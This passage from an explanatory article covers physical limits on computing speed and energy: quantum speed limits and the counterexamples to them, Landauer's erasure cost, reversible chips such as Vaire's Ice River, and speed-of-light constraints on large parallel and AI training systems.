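His only example of matter that actually changes at comparable rates is a collision between heavy atomic nuclei in an accelerator. The colliding nuclei have time for about 10,000 operations on 10,000 bits, or one operation per bit, before they fly apart.

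He also made an estimate for ordinary matter, whose mass is not converted to energy. A kilogram contains around 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each nucleus held one bit, and electrical and magnetic forces between nuclei and electrons did the processing, each bit could take part in about 10¹⁵ operations per second. The formula 4E/h gives the same rate for one electronvolt, the typical energy of a chemical bond. The total is 10⁴⁰ operations per second, about one fifty-billionth of the ultimate laptop's rate.

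Even with this gentler machine, reading 10²³ bits one after another at a trillion bits per second would take more than 3,000 years (Lloyd rounded it to 10,000). The estimate for this machine also leaves out the heat from any bits it erases.

Lloyd observed that some quantum computers of the 1990s already ran at the theorem's limit, although they were very slow. They stored bits in the magnetism of atomic nuclei, and flipping one took exactly h/4E, where E was the small energy of the nucleus's interaction with the applied magnetic field. If E also included the energy of the nuclei's mass, the same computers were very far from the limit, so whether a machine reaches it depends on which energy one counts.

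### Gates that do not lead to distinct states

Lloyd's figures assume that each operation moves some part of the machine into an orthogonal state. Without this assumption, a limit on how many orthogonal states the machine can pass through does not limit how many operations it can perform.

A system can pass through more distinct states than the number of operations it performs. Margolus and Levitin mention an undisturbed atom that never changes. To an observer moving past it, the atom passes through many distinct positions, yet it computes nothing. They therefore count only the states that a system passes through in its own rest frame. It is harder to imagine a machine that performs many operations while passing through few distinct states, because every gate that changes a bit in an ordinary computer produces a distinct (orthogonal) state, and most gates in a quantum computer come close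 to doing so.

Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, nevertheless designed such a machine. He started from Richard Feynman's scheme for a quantum computer that runs without an outside clock. One group of qubits holds the data and a second group is a counter. Each gate in the program has its own interaction, which applies the gate to the data and advances the counter by one. The interactions never change with time, so the 1998 theorem applies in full. Mathematically, the machine behaves like a particle moving along a track with one station per gate, and its position is the number of gates already applied.

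If the particle starts at a single station, every step takes it to an orthogonal state, because the counter's value changes. For a program of G gates, Jordan instead prepared a *wavepacket*, a state spread over about G stations at once. He also added G idle steps before the first gate and G after the last. The packet starts on the idle stations at the front, where no gate has yet acted on the data, and travels to the idle stations at the back, where every gate has been applied.

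When a packet this wide moves by one station, its new state overlaps almost completely with its previous one. It has to travel roughly its own width to reach an orthogonal state, so it passes through about three mutually orthogonal states on the whole journey, whether the program has a thousand gates or a billion.

Broad, smooth wave packets have little energy. Their average energy and energy spread both fall in proportion to 1/G², where G is the number of gates, while their travel time grows in proportion to G². The product of energy and time is therefore constant, even though the number of gates has no upper limit.

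Jordan analyzed a version with 2G idle steps before and after a program of G gates. A final measurement has at least an 88% chance of finding every gate completed. For that machine's energy and running time, Lloyd's formula allows at most about 46 operations, however large G is.

Such a machine still runs its program in order, even though its small energy spread makes the time at which any particular gate acts far more uncertain than the interval between one gate and the next. These uncertainties are correlated, so the gate times shift together and the gates stay in sequence.

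The construction refutes the claim that energy alone limits the rate of computing, but it does not show how to build a fast computer. If the interactions keep a fixed strength, longer programs run more slowly, at a rate proportional to 1/G, and the machine exceeds the supposed limit only because its energy falls even faster. A second design keeps a constant rate as its energy spread shrinks, but its average energy is not close to the minimum. Making the rate grow without limit at a fixed energy would require strengthening every interaction in proportion to G or G².

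Jordan left open whether unlimited speed is possible when both the energy and the strength of the interactions are limited, and whether a machine in such a delicate low-energy state could withstand noise. The counter also needs many extra qubits, about one per gate in the simplest version.

A second counterexample needs only one qubit. *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit* (Sinitsyn, 2017) describes a task in which the computer receives a long string of 0s and 1s and must output either 0 or n. The output is correct if it differs from the remainder when the number of 1s is divided by 2n. For example, if 2n is 4 and the string contains eight 1s, the remainder is 0, so the only correct output is 2. If the string contains 1,729 of them, the remainder is 1, so both 0 and 2 are correct.

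An ordinary computer keeps the running remainder in its memory, so it must flip at least one bit each time a 1 arrives. Each flip takes at least h/4ΔE, where ΔE is now the energy with which the control signal acts on the memory. Sinitsyn replaced the memory with a single spin and turned it by 180/n degrees for each 1. A signal of the same strength makes this smaller turn in 1/n of the time it needs for a 180-degree turn.

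At the end, the spin points in its original direction if the remainder is 0 and in the opposite direction if it is n. These two states are orthogonal, so one measurement can distinguish them. For any other remainder the result is random, but either answer is correct. With n = 1,000, the spin processes each character in a thousandth of the minimum time needed to flip a bit.

The task suits the trick unusually well. Nobody can read the running count halfway through, and small errors in the angle accumulate. Sinitsyn estimated that a single trapped calcium ion could process about 10,000 characters with a 10% chance of error in the critical cases. He also thought Jordan's comparison might be unfair, because a machine that imitates a circuit is not yet a complete algorithm and might have no energy-efficient way to correct its errors.

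Both machines gain speed by passing through intermediate states that no measurement could reliably tell apart. A conventional processor cannot do this, because it stores each intermediate result in a form that other parts of the chip can read. Its bit flips satisfy the theorem's premise that the states before and after can be reliably told apart, so the theorem limits how fast they can happen, provided that E includes the energy of the circuits that drive them.

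### What would restore a general speed limit

Jordan did not conclude that nature allows unlimited computing speed. He thought it unlikely, and argued that a limit must rest on more physics than energy. His main candidates were a maximum density at which one can pack qubits and a maximum speed at which signals travel. If a volume holds at most ρ qubits per cubic metre, neighbours are about ρ^(−1/3) apart. A gate that acts on two of them must wait for a signal to cross that gap, so at signal speed v it takes at least

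t ≈ ρ^(−1/3) / v.

If a computer had one qubit per atom and its atoms were about 0.2 nanometres apart, a signal at the speed of light would take about 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ seconds to travel between neighbouring qubits. Unlike the Margolus–Levitin bound, this minimum delay directly limits serial speed, to about 10¹⁸ steps per second, however much energy the computer has.

Energy could still limit computing speed by limiting how densely qubits can be packed. Jordan notes that simulations of colliding particles with total energy E use a grid of points about ħc/E apart, which suggests that experiments at that energy cannot use qubits packed more densely. Light crosses that gap in about ħ/E, which is the Margolus–Levitin time apart from a small numerical factor. Unlike the Margolus–Levitin bound, this limit depends on an assumption about density.

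Theories of gravity suggest an even more basic limit on information, roughly 10⁶⁹ bits per square metre of a region's surface. Jordan warned against simply putting that number into the formula, because the idea of neighbouring places may lose its ordinary meaning at such densities.

Later work often still treats the theorem as a limit on clock speed. *From Fundamental Dynamics to Applied Cryptography* (2026) describes quantum speed limits as defining the "clock speed" of a quantum processor. In their account of speed limits in *100 ± Δt Years of Quantum Uncertainty*, Conlon, Shajilal and colleagues (2026) repeat Lloyd's cap on logic operations per second without mentioning Jordan's counterexample.

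Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, use the formula to propose a physical measure of how hard a problem is. Computer scientists usually measure difficulty by the number of operations needed to solve a problem. The physical counterpart is the smallest value of 4Et/h among all physical processes that solve the problem, where E is the energy and t the time that a process uses. One joule used for one second counts as 6 × 10³³ units. Reilly and Lloyd argue that quantum computers come close to one operation per unit, if E is the energy of the interactions that carry out the gates. Conventional electronics performs far fewer operations per unit, because each of its gates moves millions of electrons.

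This is sound as a definition, and it lets us compare a chip, a chemical reaction and a black hole. But Reilly and Lloyd also present 4Et/h as the maximum number of logical operations a system can perform, and that claim depends on the premise that Jordan's machine violates. If his machine can be made to work despite noise, a program of a billion gates could have a physical complexity of about 46.

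## How much heat must computation release, and does heat limit speed?

The Margolus–Levitin bound concerns energy that a machine contains, and in principle a machine can keep using the same energy for as long as it runs. Real computers also turn energy into heat, which they have to get rid of. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that one common operation, erasing a bit, always produces some heat. According to *Landauer's principle*, erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least

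Q = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule pays for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

### Where the lost bit goes

Erasing a bit means setting it to a fixed value, say 0, whatever its value was before. Afterwards, nobody can tell from the bit which value it had. But the laws that govern atoms are one-to-one, which means that different starting states always lead to different final states if we include everything the process touches. The difference between the old 0 and the old 1 must therefore survive outside the bit, in the positions and motions of the atoms around it.

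The minimum heat released by resetting a bit to 0 can be found by counting states. Suppose the surroundings start in any of Ω microscopic arrangements. The bit can be 0 or 1, so there are 2Ω possible combinations at the start. At the end the bit is always 0, so the surroundings alone must have 2Ω possible arrangements. Their entropy is k times the natural logarithm of the number of arrangements, so it rises by k ln 2. A body at temperature T gains entropy Q/T when it absorbs heat Q, so the surroundings must have absorbed at least kT ln 2.

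The minimum applies in full only to a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the bit is 1 only one time in ten, resetting it loses less information, and the minimum falls to 47% of kT ln 2. If the machine holds a second copy of the bit, the minimum is zero, because the machine can reset the first bit by flipping it whenever the copy is 1. The copy still records the first bit's original value, so no information is lost.

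Most physicists accept the principle, but John Norton and a few other philosophers of physics have argued that the usual derivations are circular or rest on faulty assumptions. Defenders reply that the principle follows from the second law of thermodynamics, and physicists published derivations of this kind in 2008 and 2009. Theorists later found one real exception, in which erasure need not require any energy because the surroundings absorb the lost bit in another conserved quantity, such as angular momentum.

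### A limit on throughput

A machine that can remove P watts of heat at temperature T can erase at most P/(kT ln 2) bits per second. For one kilowatt at room temperature, the maximum is 3.5 × 10²³ bits per second. Better cooling raises this limit, and so does adding machines with their own cooling.

Landauer's formula does not include time, so the principle sets no direct limit on serial speed. A machine that erased a single bit a trillion times per second, releasing only the minimum heat each time, would give off about three billionths of a watt.

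Cooling a chip lowers the minimum heat it must release per bit, but not the minimum for the whole installation. At 4.2 kelvin, the temperature of boiling liquid helium, the chip's minimum is 4.0 × 10⁻²³ joules, about 71 times less than at room temperature. A refrigerator then has to move that heat into a warm room. Even an ideal refrigerator uses about 70 joules of work for each joule it removes, so the total heat reaching the room is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, the same as the minimum for a chip at room temperature.

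### Erasing in a hurry

Only an infinitely slow erasure can reach kT ln 2. The standard model is a small particle suspended in a fluid and moving in a landscape with two valleys. The left valley stands for 0 and the right for 1. The hill between them is high enough that random jolts from the fluid rarely carry the particle across. *The Thermodynamic Cost of Erasing Information in Finite-time* (Giorgini, Eichhorn and colleagues, 2023) studies a version in which a growing force tilts the landscape until one valley disappears. The particle ends up in the other valley wherever it began, and the force then quickly drops to zero.

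The extra heat in this model comes from friction. Dragging the particle a distance d in time t takes a force proportional to d/t. The work is force times distance, so it is proportional to d²/t, and erasing twice as fast doubles the extra heat. Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, proved that the least possible work W lies between two limits of this form:

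ln 2 + V/(2Dt) ≤ W/kT ≤ ln 2 + 2V/(Dt).

Here V is the variance of the particle's position before the erasure, and D measures how quickly the particle diffuses through the fluid. V/D is therefore roughly the time the particle would take to diffuse across the memory on its own.

The upper limit has four times as much extra heat as the lower one because a very fast erasure can push the particle only just past the midpoint. It then puts up a barrier behind the particle and lets it settle into the valley. This halves the distance the particle is pushed, and friction losses depend on the square of that distance.

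The one-over-time rule is not peculiar to particles in fluids. Zhen, Egloff and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Bound on Energy Cost of Bit Reset in Finite Time*, derived it for any memory whose random changes obey a common condition called detailed balance, which means that in thermal equilibrium every change is as frequent as its reverse. For an error-free reset, their bound is

Q ≥ kT × (ln 2 + 1/(μt)),

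where μ is the average rate at which contact with the surroundings randomizes the bit. If μt is 10, the minimum heat is about 14% above Landauer's figure. If μt is 1, it is about 2.4 times that figure.

Heat therefore forces a trade-off between serial speed and total throughput. When erasure is so fast that the second term dominates, the heat per erasure grows as 1/t, and the power each busy bit gives off grows as 1/t². Suppose a square centimetre of chip can lose only a fixed amount of heat per second. If its bits switch ten times faster, the chip can keep only a hundredth as many of them busy, and its total throughput falls to a tenth.

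### A shortest time for erasure?

In the bound from Zhen and colleagues, a large enough μ makes the extra heat negligible at any speed. Whether nature allows an arbitrarily large μ is another matter. Rolandi and Perarnau-Llobet (2022), in *Finite-time Landauer principle beyond weak coupling*, studied a bit that consists of a single place for an electron, which is either occupied or empty. A reservoir of other electrons supplies the random jolts. Strengthening the link to the reservoir speeds up erasure, but switching the link on and off also costs work. They calculated the best way to vary both the electron's energy and the link, and found

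Q ≥ kT × (ln 2 + 2.58 × ħ/(kTt)),

however strong the link becomes. The time ħ/kT, where ħ is again h/2π, is about 25 femtoseconds at room temperature. Physicists have conjectured that nothing can reach thermal equilibrium faster than this. An erasure that lasted a nanosecond would need to release only about 0.01% more than Landauer's minimum, and one that lasted a picosecond about 9% more.

Rolandi and Perarnau-Llobet suggest that ħ/kT is also the shortest timescale for erasing a bit. Their calculation does not prove this, because the formula is an approximation for slow processes and may fail at such short times. Extrapolated to 25 femtoseconds, it gives nearly five times Landauer's minimum. They argue on dimensional grounds that other kinds of memory should obey a formula of the same form, with a different constant in place of 2.58.

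If the suggestion is right, a machine at room temperature could erase the same bit at most about 4 × 10¹³ times per second. This is about 25 times slower than the rate at which Lloyd thought each bit in ordinary matter could change. But this limit on erasure would not limit the serial speed of a whole computer. The computer could write each new result into memory that other circuits had already blanked, and those circuits could erase the old values later. It would need more memory and circuits, but the chain of dependent steps would not have to wait for erasure.

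### Measurements on single bits

In 2012, physicists in Lyon and at two German universities first measured the heat from erasing a single bit. Proesmans and colleagues compared this experiment and two later ones with their theory. In all three, the extra work beyond Landauer's minimum was roughly inversely proportional to the duration for slow erasures, but it was about three to six times the least extra work possible. In 2016, another group flipped nanomagnets at room temperature using about 4.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules each, 44% above Landauer's minimum.

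*Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit* (Fridman, Keren and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test of a memory that might work inside the refrigerators of quantum computers. The memory stores a bit in the position of a vortex, a tiny whirlpool of current around one quantum of magnetic flux in a superconductor. The superconductor was a niobium strip 10 micrometres wide and 55 nanometres thick, at 4.2 kelvin. Irregularities in the metal hold a vortex in place, and where two such spots lie close together, a vortex in one can stand for 0 and a vortex in the other for 1.

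An alternating current along the strip pushed the vortex back and forth with forces of tens of femtonewtons. A magnetic sensor on a sharp tip, about 300 nanometres above the film, tracked its movement to within about 0.3 nanometres. The heat was far too small to measure with a thermometer, so the team calculated it from the motion. A vortex that moves exactly in step with the force returns all the work done on it as it moves back. If the vortex lags, some of the work has turned into heat, and the size of the lag gives the amount.

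Below a critical force, the vortex stayed in one spot and the team detected no loss. Under stronger forces, it jumped across and back in every cycle. In the best case, a full cycle used four times Landauer's minimum at that temperature, or about 1.6 × 10⁻²² joules. When the team raised the frequency from 300 to 100,000 cycles per second, the work per cycle rose about tenfold at one pair of spots but stayed the same at another.

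This experiment moved the vortex with a steady back-and-forth drive, which works whatever the bit's value. It did not erase anything, because erasure has to bring an unknown bit to a chosen value and leave it there. Fridman and colleagues only estimated the work of erasure numerically, putting it within a factor of ten of the minimum. The result is therefore evidence that a memory using very little energy is possible, but it does not test Landauer's principle. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, also notes that refrigeration considerably reduces the device's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips.

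### Memory cells that waste more when they are slow

The memory in ordinary processors behaves differently from all of these models. Its fastest kind, static random-access memory (SRAM), typically stores each bit in a loop of transistors that needs constant power to hold its value. A slower erasure draws this power for longer. Basile and Proesmans (2024), in *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory*, cite a computer architecture textbook for the finding that heat in real memory cells rises in proportion to the operation's duration, the opposite of the one-over-time rule.

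They then simulated a six-transistor cell and used machine learning to find the control voltages that erased it with the least heat. Heat again rose linearly with duration, and at the fastest speeds it levelled off at a little under 5kT, about seven times Landauer's minimum. This is consistent with the bound from Zhen and colleagues because μ is not fixed in such a cell. Higher control voltages make electrons jump more often, and μ grew as fast as the duration shrank. Erasing the cell ten times faster required only about 0.07 volts more.

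Basile and Proesmans conclude that SRAM can be erased arbitrarily fast while releasing only a finite amount of heat. This result holds within their model, which leaves out manufacturing flaws and sets no quantum limit on how often electrons can jump. If ħ/kT is the shortest time in which a system can reach thermal equilibrium, the model must fail for short enough erasure times.

A device can have both constant drains and friction. Its heat per operation would then have one part that grows with the operation's duration t and another that grows with 1/t, so some intermediate speed would waste the least heat. Present memory cells seem to run slower than that speed, where going faster still reduces the heat per operation.

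### Computing without erasing

Landauer's minimum applies to losing information, which a computer can avoid. In *reversible computing*, every step can be undone, so the minimum does not apply. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 only if both input bits are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. If all four input pairs are equally likely, the gate loses about 1.2 bits on average. The Toffoli gate does the same job without losing information. It leaves its first two bits unchanged and flips a third only if the first two are both 1.

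| Inputs | AND gate leaves | Toffoli gate leaves, if the third bit starts at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The third bit now holds the answer, and the other two show where it came from. Applying the gate again restores the starting state.

Landauer considered machines that never delete anything but thought them useless, because their records would soon fill the memory. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* describes how his IBM colleague Charles Bennett solved this problem in 1973. The computer runs the calculation forward, copies the result into blank memory, and runs the calculation backward, which returns the working memory to its blank state without erasing it. Bennett called this *uncomputation*.

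To check whether three bits a, b and c are all 1, for example, a reversible computer needs a scratch bit and a result bit, both starting at 0. One Toffoli gate puts "a AND b" into the scratch bit, and another puts "scratch AND c" into the result bit. Repeating the first gate then returns the scratch bit to 0 so it can be reused. An ordinary computer would need two gates instead of three, but would have to erase the scratch bit.

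Reversible computing also weakens Schneier's supernova argument about secret keys. He assumed that a counter must use a minimum amount of energy for every bit it changes. But each number has only one predecessor, so a reversible counter can count without releasing the minimum heat that Landauer's principle requires for erasing information.

### What reversibility costs

Uncomputing a long program takes about as many steps as running it, so the machine is busy for about twice as long. But because the answer is ready halfway through, the loss is mainly in throughput. The larger problem is the memory needed to record every step until the backward run begins.

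In 1989 Bennett showed how to save memory by taking more time. The machine divides the program into segments, saves its state only at selected checkpoints, and clears old checkpoints by running parts of the program backward. In the simplest version, a program with 1,024 segments needs room for only 11 checkpoints, but the machine has to perform about 59,000 segment runs, counting both forward and backward ones. The answer takes about 29 times as long to arrive as in an ordinary run, so saving memory this way reduces serial speed.

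Uncomputation clears the working memory but keeps the inputs and the results. A machine that runs for years must eventually store them elsewhere or erase them, and erasing them releases at least the Landauer minimum of heat for each bit.

Random errors also produce heat, as they did in Lloyd's laptop. If one operation in a million goes wrong at random, identifying each faulty operation takes about 21 bits, which the machine must later erase. It must therefore erase at least about 2 × 10⁻⁵ bits per operation on average. At that error rate, even a reversible computer with an otherwise perfect design could reduce the minimum heat by a factor of at most about 47,000 compared with a machine that erases one bit per operation.

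Reversible logic limits speed mainly because it requires slow switching to save energy. In a conventional chip, a charged wire stands for 1 and an uncharged wire for 0. The chip charges or empties each wire abruptly, which turns the stored energy into heat, so reversible logic alone saves no energy there. If the voltage rises and falls gradually instead, the heat per switch falls in inverse proportion to the time taken, and the circuit can recover most of the charge. Engineers call this *adiabatic* switching. It needs reversible logic because a circuit can empty a wire gradually only if it still has the information that shows whether the wire is charged.

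Hannah Earley, who later co-founded a company to build such chips, calculated the relation between speed and heat in 2022. She told von Hippel (2025), in *Vaire Computing aims to tame the AI energy crisis*, that halving the clock speed cuts energy use to a quarter. This must mean energy per second, since each operation uses half as much energy and the chip does half as many operations per second. Ten chips at a tenth of the speed would then match one fast chip's throughput using a tenth of its power.

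This trade-off suits work that splits into many independent parts, which is why Quanta Magazine calls AI the most promising application. But every dependent step takes ten times as long, so the slow chips would be a poor choice for Rivest's puzzle, where only the time per squaring matters.

### Vaire's test chips

Earley's company, Vaire Computing of London, has built the best-known recent hardware of this kind. She co-founded it with the entrepreneur Rodolfo Rosini, and in 2024 they hired Michael Frank, who had worked on reversible chips at MIT in the 1990s. Their design centers on a *resonator*, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth like a pendulum. The resonator raises and lowers the voltage gradually and recovers some of the energy from the wires in every cycle.

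Early reports said the technology could halve energy use. Clarke, in *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy*, attributes this figure to computer simulations made while the company was still waiting for its first chip. Kahn (2025), in *Fortune*, attributes it to initial tests of chip components and adds that nobody had independently verified the results.

Vaire tested the finished chip, Ice River, in August 2025. It used about 30% less energy than a regular chip that performed the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which summarizes a report in EE Times, gives an "energy-recovery factor" of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, a circuit that adds numbers, and says that simulations had predicted 2.

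The article describes the factor as energy recovered relative to what a conventional circuit would waste, but a circuit can't recover more energy than it had to lose. The numbers make sense if the factor is the conventional circuit's heat divided by Ice River's:

| What the resonator drove | Factor | Energy saved on this reading |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2 | 50% |
| Capacitor array | 1.77 | 44% |
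| Adder | 1.41 | 29% |

On this reading, the adder's figure agrees with the 30% in Science News and the simulated figure with the 50% in the early reports.

The capacitor array stores charge but computes nothing, so the 44% measures how well the resonator recycles energy. The saving fell to 29% when the resonator drove logic, and that logic was very simple. Earley told Clarke that the team had put most of its effort into the resonator and had deliberately left the shift registers and adders unoptimized. A working processor also has to fetch instructions, move data, and read and write large memories, so Ice River does not show how much energy one would save.

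The measurements also provide little evidence about Landauer's principle. Ordinary transistors use far more than kT ln 2 each time they switch, so nearly all of Ice River's energy saving must come from recycling charge rather than avoiding erasure.

Ice River handled data at 500 MHz, several times slower than an ordinary processor's clock. Vaire wants to reach 1 GHz, and its second chip was meant to focus on logic that can compete on speed, power and area. In March 2025, the company planned to have a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. Von Hippel mentions theoretical estimates that reversible chips could eventually be up to 4,000 times as efficient as conventional ones.

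Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, expected the technology to take a long time to become mainstream. He pointed out that cool chips can sit closer together to make up for their slowness, but buying more of them raises the cost.

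## How does the speed of light limit large and distributed machines?

Many slow, cool chips can match the throughput of one fast chip, but they take up more room, and signals need time to cross it. No signal travels faster than light in a vacuum, which covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. In optical fibre it covers about 20 centimetres, because glass slows light to roughly two-thirds of its vacuum speed. The shortest possible one-way delays are:

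| Distance | In vacuum | In fibre |
|---|---|---|
| Across a large chip, 3 cm | 0.1 ns | 0.15 ns |
| Across a campus, 1 km | 3.3 µs | 5 µs |
| Between regions, 1,000 km | 3.3 ms | 5 ms |
| Halfway round the Earth, 20,000 km | 67 ms | 100 ms |

Sending a request and receiving the reply takes at least twice as long as sending a signal one way. Real delays are longer still, because each connection along the way adds a fixed time for loading and unloading data, as Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI explains in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. The fine wires inside a chip carry signals much more slowly than light. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) points out that a signal can no longer cross a whole chip in one clock cycle, although light travels 6 centimetres in a 200-picosecond cycle.

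### Why parallel machines slow down as they grow

Take n processors that share a problem whose answer depends on all of them. Vitányi (1987), in *Locality, Communication, and Interconnect Length in Multicomputers*, worked out how three-dimensional space restricts such a machine. If each processor has volume v, the tightest arrangement is a ball of radius

R = (3nv/4π)^(1/3).

Wherever the machine puts the answer together, at least one processor is a distance R or more away. The time is therefore at least

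t ≥ R/c, which grows as n^(1/3).

A thousand times as many processors need at least ten times as long to produce one joint answer. Clever placement doesn't help much, because at most about an eighth of the processors fit within half the machine's radius of any given one.

Vitányi argued against a habit in theoretical computer science of counting steps as if messages arrived instantly. On that assumption, a machine with 2ⁿ processors can test every setting of n switches in about n steps. For 300 switches, it would need 2 × 10⁹⁰ processors. Even if each occupied only a cubic nanometre, and gravity did not crush the machine, a signal would take about 83,000 years to travel from the edge to the centre.

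The bound applies to the latency of one answer, not to throughput. If a thousand computers far apart test passwords for a week, the distance adds only a fraction of a second, when the successful one reports the password. Distance matters when processors have to combine their results often. *Supercomputers as a Continous Medium* (2024) names two common methods that require this, the conjugate gradient method for large systems of equations and the fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies. It concludes that the speed of light would soon limit both, even on machines with orders of magnitude more computing power in the same space.

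Fisher (1988), in *Your favorite parallel algorithms might not be as fast as you think*, extended the argument to include the total amount of work. In time t, signals can reach a given point only from within a distance ct. In three dimensions, that region holds a number of processors proportional to t³. Each can perform a number of steps proportional to t, so at most about t⁴ steps can contribute to the answer. A job of T steps therefore takes at least about T^(1/4) time, however many processors the machine has. On a flat machine, such as a single chip, the exponent is 1/3.

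Fisher's example was the standard way of multiplying two square matrices, which takes about m³ operations for matrices with m rows. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying matrices with 10,000 rows takes at least about 10,000 time steps on a flat machine and 1,000 on a three-dimensional one.

Shortcuts in a network reduce the number of relays on a route but not the distance. The Connection Machine, a 1980s parallel computer with 65,536 small processors, linked its chips so that a message needed at most 12 hops. Vitányi proved that the average wire in such a network must get longer as the network grows, even if wires have no thickness. A mesh, in which each processor connects only to its neighbours, keeps every wire short at any size, and Vitányi thought it might be the ultimate design for very large machines. *Fine-Grained Computation in 3-Space* (2024) likewise treats three-dimensional meshes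 as essentially the limit set by classical physics, but notes that the third dimension is always a very weak link in the stacked chips built so far.

### Heat makes the machine spread out

A solid ball of processors would be hard to cool, because its heat has to leave through its surface and any cooling technology can carry only so much heat through each square metre. If every processor erases bits at a steady rate, each gives off at least a fixed amount of heat per second, so the number that can run is at most proportional to R². For n processors, the radius R must grow as n^(1/2), and so must the time light takes to cross the ball. With a thousand times as many processors, the crossing takes about 32 times as long, rather than the ten times it would take if volume were the only limit.

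Earley (2020) concluded in *Engines of Parsimony* that only the outer shell of a large enough conventional computer can compute. The interior has to stay idle or serve as memory.

Reversible computers do better because the heat they give off per second falls with the square of their speed. A ball of radius R holds a number of processors proportional to R³ but can only shed heat in proportion to its surface, R², so each processor must run at a speed proportional to R^(−1/2). Total throughput is then proportional to R^(5/2). Doubling the radius multiplies the throughput of a conventional machine by 4 and that of a reversible one by about 5.7. Frank (1998) had already argued in *Reversibility in optimal scalable computer architectures* that a mesh of reversible chips scales better than any irreversible machine, and Earley proved that no design can improve on the R^(5/2) rule. Only total throughput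 improves, because each processor gets slower as the machine grows.

Prada and Mali (2025), in *Realizable Circuit Complexity*, derive the exponent 1/2 differently. If all n bits of an input must enter a machine at once, they have to pass through its surface, so the surface area must be proportional to n. This argument does not apply to a machine that reads its input gradually, which is subject only to Fisher's weaker bound.

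### How short could the delays be?

Bledsoe's minimum of 10⁻²⁰ seconds for reading a memory, which Bremermann published, was an early attempt to find the shortest possible delay. In a memory of volume V, a signal travels about (V/4)^(1/3) on average. Bledsoe set its travel time equal to the time ΔT that the reading itself takes, which gives V = 4c³ΔT³. By Bremermann's limit, b = 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram, a material of density d can supply at most dbΔT bits per cubic centimetre in that time. The smallest conceivable memory holds 2 bits, so

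4c³ΔT³ × dbΔT ≥ 2.

With a density of 20 grams per cubic centimetre, slightly more than that of gold, ΔT is about 8 × 10⁻²¹ seconds. Light travels only 2.5 picometres in that time, far less than the width of an atom, and the whole memory would weigh about as much as an electron. The density of a solid metal has no meaning at that scale, so the calculation doesn't describe a possible device. The choice of density has little effect on the result, however, because ΔT varies inversely with the fourth root of the density, so matter 10,000 times denser would shorten it only tenfold. A parallel machine can avoid this minimum by reading many memories at once.

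In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd measured how parallel a machine is by dividing the time a signal takes to cross it by the time a bit takes to flip. Light crosses his one-litre computer in about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds, and a bit flips in about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Each bit could therefore flip about 10¹⁰ times before a signal from the far side arrived.

Compressing the machine makes it more serial. In the extreme case, the one-kilogram machine becomes a black hole with a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres, and the ratio falls to ln 2/π, or about 0.2. Every bit can then affect every other in roughly the time it takes to flip one bit. The number of operations per second stays the same, but the memory shrinks from 2 × 10³¹ bits to 4 × 10¹⁶. Nobody knows whether a black hole can compute anything useful, and one this small would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

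Present hardware has a much lower ratio of signal-crossing time to clock-tick time than Lloyd's one-litre computer. If chips tick two billion times per second, a signal crosses a one-kilometre campus in about 10,000 ticks and reaches the other side of the Earth in 200 million. By this measure, even a planet covered in such chips would be less parallel than Lloyd's computer.

### What AI chips have to exchange

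A language model is a large set of numbers, called *parameters*, arranged in layers. Training adjusts them in many small steps. In each step, the chips run a batch of text through the layers, calculate how every parameter should change to improve the model's predictions (the *gradient*), and update the parameters. The next step starts from the updated values.

Companies divide this work among thousands of chips in several ways at once. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* lists four:

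| Method | What the chips divide | When they must communicate |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The text in a batch | Once per step, to combine gradients |
| Pipeline parallelism | The layers | Each time text moves on to layers on another chip |
| Expert parallelism | Specialized sub-networks within a layer | In each layer, to send text to the right ones and collect the results |
| Tensor parallelism | The matrices within a layer | After every one or two matrix multiplications |

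Frequent small exchanges suffer mainly from latency, and rare large ones from low *bandwidth*, the amount of data a link can carry per second.

In November 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, calculated how large a training run these exchanges would allow. A common rule recommends training a model with N parameters on 20N *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. With B tokens in each batch, that takes 20N/B steps. If chips share every matrix multiplication, each step includes at least four exchanges per layer, two on the way forward through the model and two on the way back. For L layers and a delay of t for each exchange, the run lasts at least

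(20N/B) × 4L × t.

Epoch AI estimated the largest model that could be trained in three months, assuming 120 layers, 4 million tokens per batch and 9 microseconds per exchange. Each step would take at least 4.3 milliseconds, which limits the model to about 400 trillion parameters and the training run to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Epoch AI called this limit the "latency wall" because adding chips would not raise it. Most of the 9-microsecond delay came from equipment and software rather than the speed of light, since light travels 1.8 kilometres through fibre in that time, many times the length of a machine hall.

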